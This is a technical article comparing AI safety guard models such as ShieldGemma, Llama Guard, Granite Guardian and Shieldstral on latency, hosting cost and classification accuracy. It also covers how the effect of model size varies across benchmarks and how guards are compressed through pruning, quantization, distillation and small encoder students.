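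|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 133 times | 23 times |
| Verdict and final formatted answer | 19 times | 11 times |
| Verdict, answer and reconstructed reasoning | 3.5 times | 4.6 times |

When ARBITER checks one text at a time, it has to load all its weights for every word of reasoning it writes, so skipping the reasoning saves a lot of time. In a batch of 50, each load serves all 50 texts, so skipping the reasoning saves less time. A product with little traffic would get a speedup closer to the first column, and a busy one closer to the second.

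Hardware also makes a large difference. NVIDIA says its Groq 3 LPX system serves decision models (classifiers that return probabilities instead of text) up to 20 times faster than the setups security companies commonly use. NVIDIA sells the system and made the measurements, so a buyer has good reason to repeat them. A 20-fold speedup would nearly offset the extra arithmetic that a 27B guard needs compared with a 1B one.

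A useful ranking requires testing every model with the same GPU, software, texts and batch size. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, comes close. It timed each guard on the same 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 practice requests. All the models ran on GPUs in the class of NVIDIA's newer B200, except OpenAI's moderation service, which runs on OpenAI's own servers.

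The design of such a test still affects which models do well. Artificial Analysis timed the full response, so a guard that writes structured output takes longer than one that stops after a single word. It gave ShieldGemma 9B one broad guideline instead of Google's four principles, so a developer who uses all four would need about four times the compute. It also left the reply out of every prompt, so the results don't cover output checks. Because each request ran alone, the times reflect the wait on an idle server. The cost under heavy traffic depends on how many checks a GPU can complete per second.

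Developers now often compare guards on price and speed as well as accuracy. For example, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril and colleagues at Red Hat, 2026) compares the decision model Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on all three.

### What written reasoning adds

When a guard reasons before giving its verdict, the check goes from nearly all prefill to mostly decoding. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) measured the effect for their 8B guard, ARBITER, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. ARBITER writes an argument that the prompt is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then compares them, with limits of 24, 24 and 40 tokens respectively. On one H100, the average check took 0.664 seconds, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard that didn't reason.

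This result agrees fairly well with the estimate for decoding. If the model used all 88 tokens, the extra 0.597 seconds is 6.8 ms per token. The theoretical minimum is 4.8 ms, which real software rarely reaches.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found much smaller relative delays with much longer reasoning. Their guard used the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. With no limit on its reasoning, it wrote about 300 tokens, and checks took 170.7% longer than without reasoning. When they trained it to reason in one sentence of about 15 tokens, checks took 34.9% longer.

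For a single check on an idle H100, 300 output tokens would take at least 1.4 seconds, over 30 times as long as prefill for 1,000 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues' increase was much smaller, probably because they used eight A100 GPUs and software that continually groups requests into batches, so many texts shared each load of the weights. Islam and colleagues point out that the two studies' absolute times aren't comparable. A developer with light traffic can expect a relative delay closer to ARBITER's tenfold increase, or a larger one if the reasoning is longer.

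The delay buys little accuracy when the policy is familiar. The table shows average F1 scores for guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on the same data:

| Version | Reasoning tokens | Safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Unrestricted reasoning | About 300 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence | About 15 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 0 | 0.847 | 0.855 |

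On the ordinary safety tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as 300 tokens. The version trained with reasoning half the time scored highest with reasoning switched off, so it seems to have kept the benefit without writing any reasoning during the check. On custom policies, which included bans on tax and financial advice, full reasoning scored 0.023 higher than the best version without it. The extra time is therefore easier to justify when a product's rules differ from the ones the guard was trained on.

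The delay is longer still when a developer uses a large general-purpose model as the guard. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), two dedicated systems answered in 0.038 and 0.053 seconds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large took up to 8.6 seconds when prompted to reason. Newer models and hardware may be faster, but a large model still needs a separate pass for every token of reasoning.

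### What hosted checks cost

Some companies run open-weight guards for customers and charge by the token. Cloudflare lists Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B at $0.484 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens. A million checks of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $484, nearly all of it for input.

The ten-turn conversation would cost about 1.3 cents if the application sent the full history each time, and about a quarter of a cent if the guard processed every token only once. Over a million conversations, the difference is roughly $10,900.

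An input token costs 16 times as much as an output token on this price list, even though an output token takes far more GPU time when a check runs alone. A provider's prices therefore needn't follow its underlying costs. The low output price barely affects the bill, because a Llama Guard verdict is only a few tokens long.

The hosted price is also well above the cost of the computation. At 40 ms each, a million checks would take 11 hours on an H100, or about $33 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The hosted price has to cover idle GPU time, networking, staff and profit as well.

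Whether renting a GPU is cheaper than using a hosted service depends on traffic. At $3 an hour, a GPU costs $72 a day even if it sits idle, and the same money would pay for about 150,000 hosted checks of 1,000 tokens each. A product that runs fewer checks a day would save money with the hosted service. A busier product might save money by renting a GPU, which could in theory complete about two million such checks a day, although engineering time would reduce the saving.

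### Delay to the user and compute spent

How long a check makes the user wait depends on more than how much compute it uses. Artificial Analysis notes that an application can often hide the delay from an input check by running it alongside the host. Suppose the guard and the host start together on separate GPUs, and the application holds back the host's first words until the verdict arrives. An 8B guard needs about 48 ms for a 1,000-token prompt and its template. If the host takes longer than that to produce its first word, the check adds no delay for the user, but the guard still does the same amount of arithmetic.

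Running the guard and the host at the same time wastes some of the host's work when the guard blocks a prompt. If the guard blocks 1% of prompts, and the application stops the host as soon as a verdict arrives, the waste is at most about 1% of the host's prefill. During an attack, when most prompts may be harmful, waiting for the verdict before starting the host could save compute. The guard also needs its own hardware for the parallel setup to work well, because two models on one GPU slow each other down.

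Separate policies can run in parallel too. Four ShieldGemma 9B calls on a 1,000-token prompt take about 207 ms one after another and 52 ms on four GPUs, using about 83 trillion FLOPs in total either way. Waiting a few milliseconds to batch more texts together lowers the cost of each check but lengthens the delay.

The delay from an output check is harder to hide, because the guard can't check text that the host model hasn't generated yet. Suppose the host generates 50 tokens a second and the reply has 500 tokens. With a single check at the end, the user waits ten seconds for the reply and then 32 ms for an 8B guard. Almost all of the delay comes from holding back the text, so a smaller guard would hardly shorten it. With a check every 50 tokens, the first words appear after about one second, and the guard can check each piece while the host generates the next. The guard then does seven times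 as much arithmetic, which uses about 0.2 seconds of GPU time, but the user can start reading nine seconds sooner.

NVIDIA recommends checking an agent's tool calls before they run. Deleting a file or sending a payment may be impossible to undo, so the application has to wait for the verdict, and each check adds its full time to the session. An 8B guard needs at least 0.32 seconds to check 8,000 tokens. A hundred such checks in a row would add at least 32 seconds, or 108 seconds with a 27B guard.

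## How much accuracy a larger guard model buys

On the same text, ShieldGemma 27B does 13.5 times as much arithmetic as ShieldGemma 2B. Comparing sizes within one family gives the clearest evidence of how much accuracy the extra arithmetic adds, because the developer trained those models on much the same data. Models in a family can still differ in more than size. Llama Guard 3-1B, for instance, comes from a newer base model than the 8B version and covers 13 hazards instead of 14.

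### Small and large guards from the same family

Google tested all three sizes of ShieldGemma on two public sets of texts and two of its own. The table shows the AUPRC for each.

| Size | OpenAI's moderation texts | ToxicChat | Google's prompts | Google's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.887 | 0.802 |
| 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.894 | 0.817 |
| 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.883 | 0.806 |

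*ShieldGemma* reports that, on average, the 9B model scores 1.2% higher than the 2B model on the public tests, and the 27B model 1.7% higher. These are percentage points, since the 2B model averages about 0.83 and the 27B about 0.85. The 27B model's gain comes entirely from ToxicChat. On Google's own two tests, it averages the same as the 2B model.

IBM compared sizes in all three families on one pool of public tests. The second column uses the rounded sizes in the models' names.

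| Step | Growth in parameters | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B to 9B | 4.5 times | 0.748 to 0.753 | 0.704 to 0.707 |
| ShieldGemma 9B to 27B | 3 times | 0.753 to 0.772 | 0.707 to 0.718 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B to 8B | 8 times | 0.796 to 0.826 | 0.775 to 0.819 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B to 8B | 4 times | 0.782 to 0.871 | 0.746 to 0.846 |

Some of these size increases are smaller when measured by the exact parameter counts on GuardBench, an independent leaderboard for guard models. Llama Guard 3 grows about fivefold and Granite Guardian about threefold. With either count, larger increases in size don't consistently bring larger gains in accuracy. Granite Guardian gained the most from one of the smaller increases, while ShieldGemma gained only 0.024 in AUC from 2B to 27B.

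For Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, the larger model mainly raised fewer false alarms. With their default verdicts, Granite's 2B and 8B models caught 75% and 74% of the harmful texts. Judging by their precision, the 2B model flagged about 32% of the harmless texts and the 8B about 14%. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 58% of the harmful texts and flagged about 12% of the harmless ones, while the 8B caught 61% and flagged about 7%.

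Pooling the tests makes Granite's gain look larger than it is on any one kind of text. From 2B to 8B, AUC rises by 0.089 on the pool but by an average of 0.046 over six separate tests. The 2B model had an AUC of at least 0.832 on each separate test but only 0.782 on the pool, which can happen when a model gives harmless texts from one source higher scores than harmful texts from another. A product that applies one threshold to very different kinds of text would benefit from the larger gain. If its traffic is uniform, the gain would be closer to 0.046.

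Padhi and colleagues' separate results also show where size helps. The next table averages the AUC over three prompt tests (AegisSafetyTest, ToxicChat and OpenAI's texts) and three reply tests (BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and XSTest).

| Family | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2B to 27B | 0.774 to 0.821 | 0.757 to 0.766 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B to 8B | 0.816 to 0.868 | 0.862 to 0.870 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B to 8B | 0.848 to 0.927 | 0.894 to 0.907 |

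In every family, the larger model was clearly better on prompts and barely better on replies. A likely reason is that a harmful reply contains the harmful material, while the guard must often infer the user's intent from a prompt. If the pattern holds for a product's own traffic, the developer could check inputs with a large guard and outputs with a small one. The six tests provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because SafeRLHF takes its prompts from BeaverTails.

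### Why ShieldGemma scores 0.8 in one paper and 0.4 in another

Google reports F1 scores of about 0.7 to 0.8 for ShieldGemma, but in IBM's pooled comparison the three sizes scored between 0.40 and 0.44. A guard that flagged every text in IBM's pool would have scored about 0.57. Even on the same 1,680 texts from OpenAI, the 9B model's F1 was 0.821 in Google's test and 0.234 in IBM's.

One cause is that the two companies used different policies. Google checked each text against all eight of OpenAI's category definitions and kept the highest score. IBM used only the principle on dangerous content, which doesn't cover the many sexual and hateful texts in this set. IBM measured an AUC of only 0.721 for the 9B model here, which a poor threshold can't explain.

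The threshold also affects the score. Google reports F1 at the threshold that worked best on each test, which slightly overstates how well the model would do in a real product, where the threshold has to be set before the traffic arrives. IBM in effect used 0.5. In OpenAI's set, 522 of the 1,680 texts are harmful, so a threshold of zero, which flags every text, gives an F1 of 0.47. The best threshold can't score lower, so changing only the threshold would have raised IBM's 0.234 to at least 0.47, closing about 40% of the gap.

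The 27B model's low F1 on ToxicChat, 0.177, was probably due mostly to the threshold. Its AUC there was 0.880, so it ranked the prompts fairly well but still classified most of the harmful ones as safe.

Differences in labels and formatting explain some of the rest. In ToxicChat, IBM counted a prompt as harmful if people had marked it as toxic or as a jailbreak, whereas Google used only the toxicity label. Google put OpenAI's texts in the template's reply slot and left the user's prompt empty, while IBM treated them as prompts. The raters for Google's own test sets applied the policies Google had used in training, which favours ShieldGemma.

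Google's figure is thus closer to what a developer would get by writing a policy for each harm and tuning the threshold. IBM's shows what can happen with one default policy and no tuning. These choices can matter far more than size. On OpenAI's texts, the 2B model had an F1 of 0.812 with eight definitions, one per call, and the best threshold, while the 27B model scored 0.227 with one principle and the default threshold. Eight calls to the 2B model take about 60% as much arithmetic as one call to the 27B.

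Results from Mistral also suggest that matching the policy to the harm matters. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 52.0% for ShieldGemma 9B on English prompts from two general safety datasets, at a threshold of 0.5. The model scored 86.0% on hate and harassment and 96.7% on privacy violations at the same threshold, but with a question written for each category. The texts also differed, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

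### What developers' comparisons of their own models can show

Google and IBM each found that their own models were the most accurate. Google reported an average AUPRC 10.8 points above that of the first Llama Guard, and IBM reported the highest pooled AUC and F1 for Granite Guardian 8B. Even if both companies reported their results honestly, the results may give developers little help in choosing a guard. IBM used the umbrella definition of harm that it had trained Granite Guardian on, and it didn't check whether the rival models had seen any of the test texts in training.

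Comparisons between sizes are more reliable because every size in a family gets the same policy, threshold and texts, but a poor setup can still distort them. IBM tested ShieldGemma with only the dangerous content principle, so a model could score higher by applying that principle too broadly, to insults or sexual content. The small gain from 2B to 27B may therefore partly reflect how loosely each model applies the policy.

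An independent tester avoids the conflict of interest but still has to choose a policy. Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy for the guards that accept one, including ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian 4.1. It reports recall separately from specificity, the share of safe texts that a guard allows, because one guard may miss more harmful texts while another with the same F1 blocks more safe ones.

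### Results when false alarms must be rare

Most of these scores come from settings where a guard flags many harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 10%, a product that receives a million harmless messages a day would wrongly refuse 100,000 of them. The appendix to IBM's paper shows how much harmful text each guard catches when the threshold limits the false positive rate to 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

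| Guard | 10% false positives | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 40.0% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 40.3% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 39.9% | 19.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 54.6% | 24.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |

At the 1% limit, even the best of these guards missed about two-thirds of the harmful texts. Size made a larger relative difference at this limit than at the 10% limit. Granite Guardian 8B caught 57% more harmful texts than the 2B at the 1% limit and 34% more at the 10% limit. The larger Llama Guard 3 model caught 30% more than the smaller one at the 1% limit and 19% more at the 10% limit. ShieldGemma's sizes performed nearly equally at each limit.

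The last column is too noisy to rank the models. The pool has about 6,400 harmless texts, so a 0.1% limit allows only about six false alarms. A few harmful texts mislabelled as harmless could use up that allowance and force the threshold much higher. Llama Guard 3 1B's better result than the 8B's in this column is therefore little reason to prefer it.

A smaller guard can do better than a larger one when few false positives are allowed, if its scores are more finely graded. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that returns only a label, with a 1.24-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning first. The two were about equally accurate overall, but LeanGuard caught far more harmful text at a strict false positive rate. The reasoning changed the larger model's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na found that nearly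 all of another reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which may explain why such models do badly at strict false positive rates. If hundreds of harmless texts have the same score as the harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

### What a guard changes in the host's replies

Benchmarks measure how well a guard classifies texts, but a developer also needs to know how many harmful replies it prevents. A guard improves safety only when it blocks a harmful request or reply that the host model would otherwise have let through. If the host model already refuses the obvious requests, the guard's value depends on how many of the harder ones it catches.

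Meta found that using Llama Guard 3 8B to check both the inputs and outputs of Llama 3 405B cut violations by 65% on average across eight languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The reduction ranged from 86% in English to 48% in Italian. False refusals rose by 102% in English, 62% in Hindi and between 27% and 39% in the other six languages. The guard seems to flag less text of every kind outside English, so it prevents fewer violations and causes fewer extra refusals. These changes are relative to Llama 3's rates without the guard, which may differ between languages.

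The effect was smaller for requests to help with cyberattacks. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, using Llama Guard 3 on both inputs and outputs reduced violations by 50.4% for the 405B host model and 53.9% for the 70B host model.

Meta's tests used only the 8B guard, so they don't show how much protection a developer would lose with the 1B. As a rough estimate from IBM's figures, Granite Guardian 2B would miss about 50 of 100 harmful texts at a 10% false positive rate, and the 8B would miss about 32. The difference in harmful replies would be smaller if the host model refused many of the 18 requests that only the larger guard caught.

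### GuardBench and the models of 2025 and 2026

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 40 safety datasets to make guard models easier to compare. Bassani and Sanchez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and don't sell a guard model. Their leaderboard uses more than 30,000 English prompts, more than 33,000 English exchanges, and similar numbers of prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column is the average over those four languages.

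| Guard | English prompts | English replies | Prompts in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.2 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85.6 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.3 |
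| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |

These results agree with IBM's on the main points. ShieldGemma gained almost nothing from more parameters, and Llama Guard 3 improved on prompts but not on English replies. Granite Guardian 3.0 is an exception on replies, where its 8B model was also 4.5 points better.

A developer can improve a guard model without making it larger, as the two versions of Granite Guardian show. Across all the leaderboard's tests, the 3.0 models averaged 79.2 at 2B and 85.5 at 8B. Version 3.1 raised the 2B model to 84.3 and the 8B to 86.4. The update cut the 8B model's lead from 6.3 points to 2.1, and the newer 2B model scored within 1.2 points of the older 8B with about a third of the parameters.

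In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research attributes much of Granite Guardian's success to the quality of its training data. It also notes that the benchmark's paper came out before the Granite models did. However, only five of the benchmark's 40 datasets were new, so some of the older ones may overlap with the guards' training data.

The newest Granite model on the leaderboard is version 3.2, so most of the evidence on 2026 guard models comes from their developers. Granite Guardian 4.1 is the same size as version 3.3 but is much better at checking several requirements at once, though not at detecting harm (see the first section). A new version can therefore improve greatly at one skill without gaining parameters or improving at others.

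Mistral bases its claim that Shieldstral can match a guard nearly seven times its size on a tie with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, in which both averaged an F1 of 84.9% on text. The OpenAI model needs much more memory than Shieldstral, but it does a similar amount of arithmetic per token because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Most of its extra computation comes from the reasoning it writes before each verdict.

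Shieldstral also scored far higher than Llama Guard 4, a dense 12B model, on English prompts (91.4% against 56.9%). This comparison has some of the same problems as IBM's ShieldGemma results. One of the two test datasets measures toxic language, and Llama Guard's taxonomy has no general category for insults. Mistral kept the test samples out of Shieldstral's training data but trained it on many public safety datasets, so it had probably learned labelling conventions closer to those in the tests.

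### A test in which the smallest guard won

*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) concludes, contrary to most of this evidence, that smaller specialised models often provide better security than larger general ones. It tested five Llama Guard models on 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each of the main security risks listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 76% of the attacks, while the 8B detected 33%. A compressed 8B and an 11B version for images and text each detected 28%, and the older Llama Guard 2 detected 7%.

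The gap between 76% and 33% is too wide to be chance, but the test can't show that the 1B model is the better guard, because every prompt was an attack. A model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. An ordinary 1B Llama model with no guard training scored 73%, which suggests that small models simply answered "unsafe" more often in this setup. In IBM's tests, which included harmless texts, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged more of the harmless texts than the 8B model and caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones.

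The policy was also a poor match, because the OWASP list includes risks, such as tampered software components and requests that use up computing resources, that Llama Guard's taxonomy mostly doesn't cover. For some of these prompts, "safe" may be the correct verdict under Meta's policy. Shahin and Alsmadi describe asking every model whether the prompt was safe, a looser question than the one in Meta's template. Their memory figure of 4.89 GB for the 8B model is also hard to explain, since its weights take about 16 GB in the format they describe. A fairer test would add harmless security questions, such as how to protect a server from the same attacks, and would use each guard's own template.

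### Languages, context and subtle cases

Supporters of larger guards can argue that average scores hide the cases where size matters most. A larger base model has usually learned more about less common languages, can connect more pieces of information, and may be better at recognising unstated intent.

The evidence is mixed on whether a larger guard model helps more in other languages than in English. On GuardBench prompts, moving from Llama Guard 3 1B to 8B added 10 F1 points in the four other languages but only 4.5 in English. The larger Granite Guardian 3.0 also gained more outside English, by 7.2 points against 4.8. In version 3.1 the gains were similar, at 2.2 points outside English and 2.8 in English. Mistral's tests of newer guards, which cover many more languages, show even less connection with size.

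| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3B | 91.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety, 4B | 88.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85.6 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 56.9 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 87.7 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 82.3 |

NVIDIA's 4B Nemotron beat the 8B and 12B models in every column and was within two points of the 20B. It ran without written reasoning in this test, while the 20B model reasoned at length. A developer who needs Indonesian would do better to look for good Indonesian results than for a larger guard.

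The best evidence comes from checks of whether a document supports a reply, which require the guard to compare two texts. Granite Guardian's average AUC on nine such tests rose from 0.800 at 2B to 0.854 at 8B. The gain was 0.137 on one set of news summaries and only 0.007 on another. But WeCheck, a 0.4B model built only for this task, averaged 0.850, and an 11B model built for it averaged 0.815. A small specialized model can therefore match a general guard about 20 times its size, although a developer would need other models for other risks. IBM suggests a 38-million-parameter model for products with strict limits on cost or delay, provided they only need to detect hate, abuse and profanity. None of these comparisons tests whether a larger guard is better at detecting a harmful request spread over a long conversation.

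The strongest argument for a larger model is its accuracy on subtle cases, but the gains are uneven. Google observed that its larger models did slightly better on new kinds of harm and unfamiliar styles of text, but said this needed more experiments. The larger gains on prompts in IBM's tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI's 20B model scored highest in Mistral's test of closely related policies, but this may be due to its written reasoning rather than its size. The 4B Nemotron, which also used reasoning in this test, beat the 20B model on physical harm (94.2% to 91.4%) and sexual abuse (93.5% to 91.0%).

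## How a separate guard model is made cheaper to run

A guard needs memory for its weights and does arithmetic on every token. The memory determines which devices can run the guard, and the arithmetic limits how many checks a GPU can finish per second. A technique that reduces one may barely change the other. Developers can reduce these requirements by changing the model or by giving it fewer tokens to process.

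### Compressing Llama Guard 3-1B for a phone

Fedorov and colleagues reduced Meta's 1B guard from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1.2 billion parameters. This model uses one large matrix both to look up each input token's starting vector (its embedding) and to compute the output logits. The phone software can't share a matrix between the two steps, so the phone must store two copies, and the model takes up as much space as one with 1.5 billion parameters.

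The sizes below come from the paper. The effects on arithmetic are estimates from its parameter counts.

| Step | Size afterwards | Effect on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.8 GB | |
| Fewer and narrower layers | 2.1 GB | 39% less per input token |
| 4-bit weights in the layers and output matrix | 0.9 GB | Same number of operations, on smaller numbers |
| 4-bit embeddings | 0.5 GB | None |
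| 20 output tokens instead of 128,000 | 0.4 GB | 30% less per output token |

The first step, pruning, cut the model from 16 layers to 12 and narrowed the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms a token's vector after attention, from 8,192 neurons to 6,400. To choose which layers to remove, the team measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output vectors, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A layer that hardly changes its input has a similarity close to 1, so the layers with high similarity are the ones that make little difference. The paper says the reverse, that layers with low similarity can be removed, but this is probably a slip in the wording, since removing the layers that change the vectors most would badly damage the model. For the MLP, the team scored each neuron by its average squared activation, which is low for neurons that usually stay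 near zero.

The next step, quantization, stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. Each group of 256 weights has its own scale:

scale = largest absolute weight in the group / 7.5

stored value = weight / scale, rounded to a whole number from −8 to 7

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02. Dividing a weight of 0.065 by the scale gives 3.25, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.06 instead. The team fine-tuned the model with this rounding in place so the other weights could adjust to the errors. The embeddings made up 23% of the pruned model, and rounding them to 4 bits hardly affected accuracy, even without further training.

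Llama Guard uses only 20 output tokens: the two verdict words, the numbers 1 to 14, and a few symbols. The team deleted the output matrix's weights for all other tokens, which reduced it from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000. This speeds up decoding, because the phone would otherwise load and multiply the whole matrix for every output token. It barely speeds up prefill, where the model needs logits only at the last position. However, a developer can't later train this model to explain its verdicts or answer "yes" and "no".

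Finally, the team used distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Unlike a plain "unsafe" label, a probability of 0.7 also shows that a text is borderline. The paper identifies the teacher as Llama Guard 2-8B in one place and Llama Guard 3-8B in another. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

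| Guard | Size | English F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% |

The compressed model scored 0.5 points higher in English than the full 1B model, but distillation added 1.3 points to its score, and the paper describes distillation only for the compressed model. A distilled 1B model without compression would probably have scored higher than both. The compressed model also raised about twice as many false alarms as the 8B model.

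The losses were larger in other languages. The paper says that the compressed model matched or beat the 1B on F1 in five of eight non-English languages, but its table shows four: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. German could be the fifth if a shortfall of 0.004 counts as a match. The introduction also claims a better false positive rate in five languages, but in the table the rate stayed the same in Italian and Spanish and rose in the other six. In French the rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, and F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.873, so a developer with French users has good reason to test the compressed model before adopting it.

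On a Motorola Razr, using only the phone's CPU, the model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. The first token is the verdict, and a category code after it adds only about a tenth of a second. Checking both the prompt and the reply could add up to five seconds to an exchange. That may be acceptable for an app that has to work offline, but it is far slower than a guard on a data-centre GPU.

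### Mixture-of-experts guards

Meta used a different kind of pruning for Llama Guard 4. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, Meta kept only the shared expert (a subnetwork) in each of Llama 4 Scout's expert layers. The shared expert is the natural part to keep because it processed every token during Scout's training, while each optional expert processed only some.

IBM made the dense *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* by removing about 30% of the parameters from its 3.1 8B guard, alternating between pruning and "healing", which means retraining the model to recover lost accuracy. For version 3.2, IBM also derived a guard from its 3B-A800M model, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion parameters, of which about 800 million are active for any token.

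The table shows how differently these methods affect memory and arithmetic. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier table of costs.

| Model | Memory for weights | FLOPs for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4 GB | 4 trillion |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B-A800M | 6 GB | 1.6 trillion |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 10 GB | 10 trillion |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 16 trillion |
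| Llama Guard 4 12B | 24 GB | 24 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 218 GB | 34 trillion |

Pruning Scout to make Llama Guard 4 cut memory by 89% but arithmetic by only about 30%. The main benefit is that Llama Guard 4 fits on one H100, while Scout needs at least three at the same precision. The 3B-A800M guard needs more memory than the dense 2B model but does only 40% as much arithmetic.

That saving doesn't always make a check faster. Different tokens use different experts, so even a fairly short text can require the GPU to load most of the 3 billion parameters. On an H100, loading all 6 GB takes about 1.8 ms, which is also how long the arithmetic takes for roughly 450 tokens. With fewer tokens than that, loading determines how long the check takes. The speedup is greatest for long texts, or on a busy server that processes many texts together.

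It is unclear how much accuracy is lost in either case. IBM describes the loss for its new sizes as "minimal". Meta compares Llama Guard 4 with Llama Guard 3, not with a guard made from all of Scout, so its results don't show how much accuracy was lost by removing experts.

### Small students and encoders

A guard can be far smaller than 1B parameters if it doesn't need to follow a written policy. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues described small guards designed to run on CPUs. They had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, using seven categories. The labeling took about eight hours on a small GPU. They then trained several student models on the labels.

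The student models included DistilBERT, an encoder, which processes a text in one pass and returns scores for each category instead of generating words. The test set contained 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, many of which looked dangerous.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Median CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
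| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT student | 66M | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

DistilBERT has about 1/120 as many parameters as its teacher and caught more harmful prompts, but it flagged twice as many harmless ones. Lowering the teacher's threshold might produce a similar result. The Qwen student flagged 23 harmless prompts and the teacher flagged 29, which is also weak evidence that the student is better. The harmless prompts came from some of the same datasets as the training prompts, which may have helped the students.

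The Qwen student's time is for an 8-bit version, while the accuracy figures are for the full-precision model. Using 8-bit weights lowered the student's average F1 from 0.503 to 0.467 on a standard test of whether the guard picks the right category. An even smaller encoder, the 22-million-parameter MiniLM, took under 8 ms but flagged 20.7% of the harmless prompts.

One training choice mattered far more than the others. About two-thirds of the prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a student could achieve a low loss by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave positive examples of each category extra weight:

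weight = √(examples outside the category / examples in the category), up to a maximum of 12

This weighting makes each positive self-harm example count roughly eight times as much. When the team removed it for one small student model, the model's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196.

The students also inherited the teacher's weaknesses. Like the teacher, they often classified harmful advice as safe. The students' seven categories are fixed, so adding another means labelling the data and training again. They handle only English, and the training method covers prompts but not replies.

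LEG, the encoder guard from Islam and Surdeanu, has some of the same limits. It was among the fastest guards in the earlier timings, and it marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. An encoder is better suited to marking words because each token can attend to the words on both sides of it. In "How do I kill a Linux process?", the activation at "kill" can reflect the words that follow it, which is impossible in Llama Guard.

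LEG's training also addresses such words by adding a penalty when the model misjudges a word that usually appears in the same kind of context, such as "kill" in a violent request. It drops the penalty when the context is unusual for that word, as in a question about computer processes. Hiding the word that LEG base ranked as most unsafe lowered its F1 on one test from 86.5% to 66.7%, which shows that the marked words affect its verdicts.

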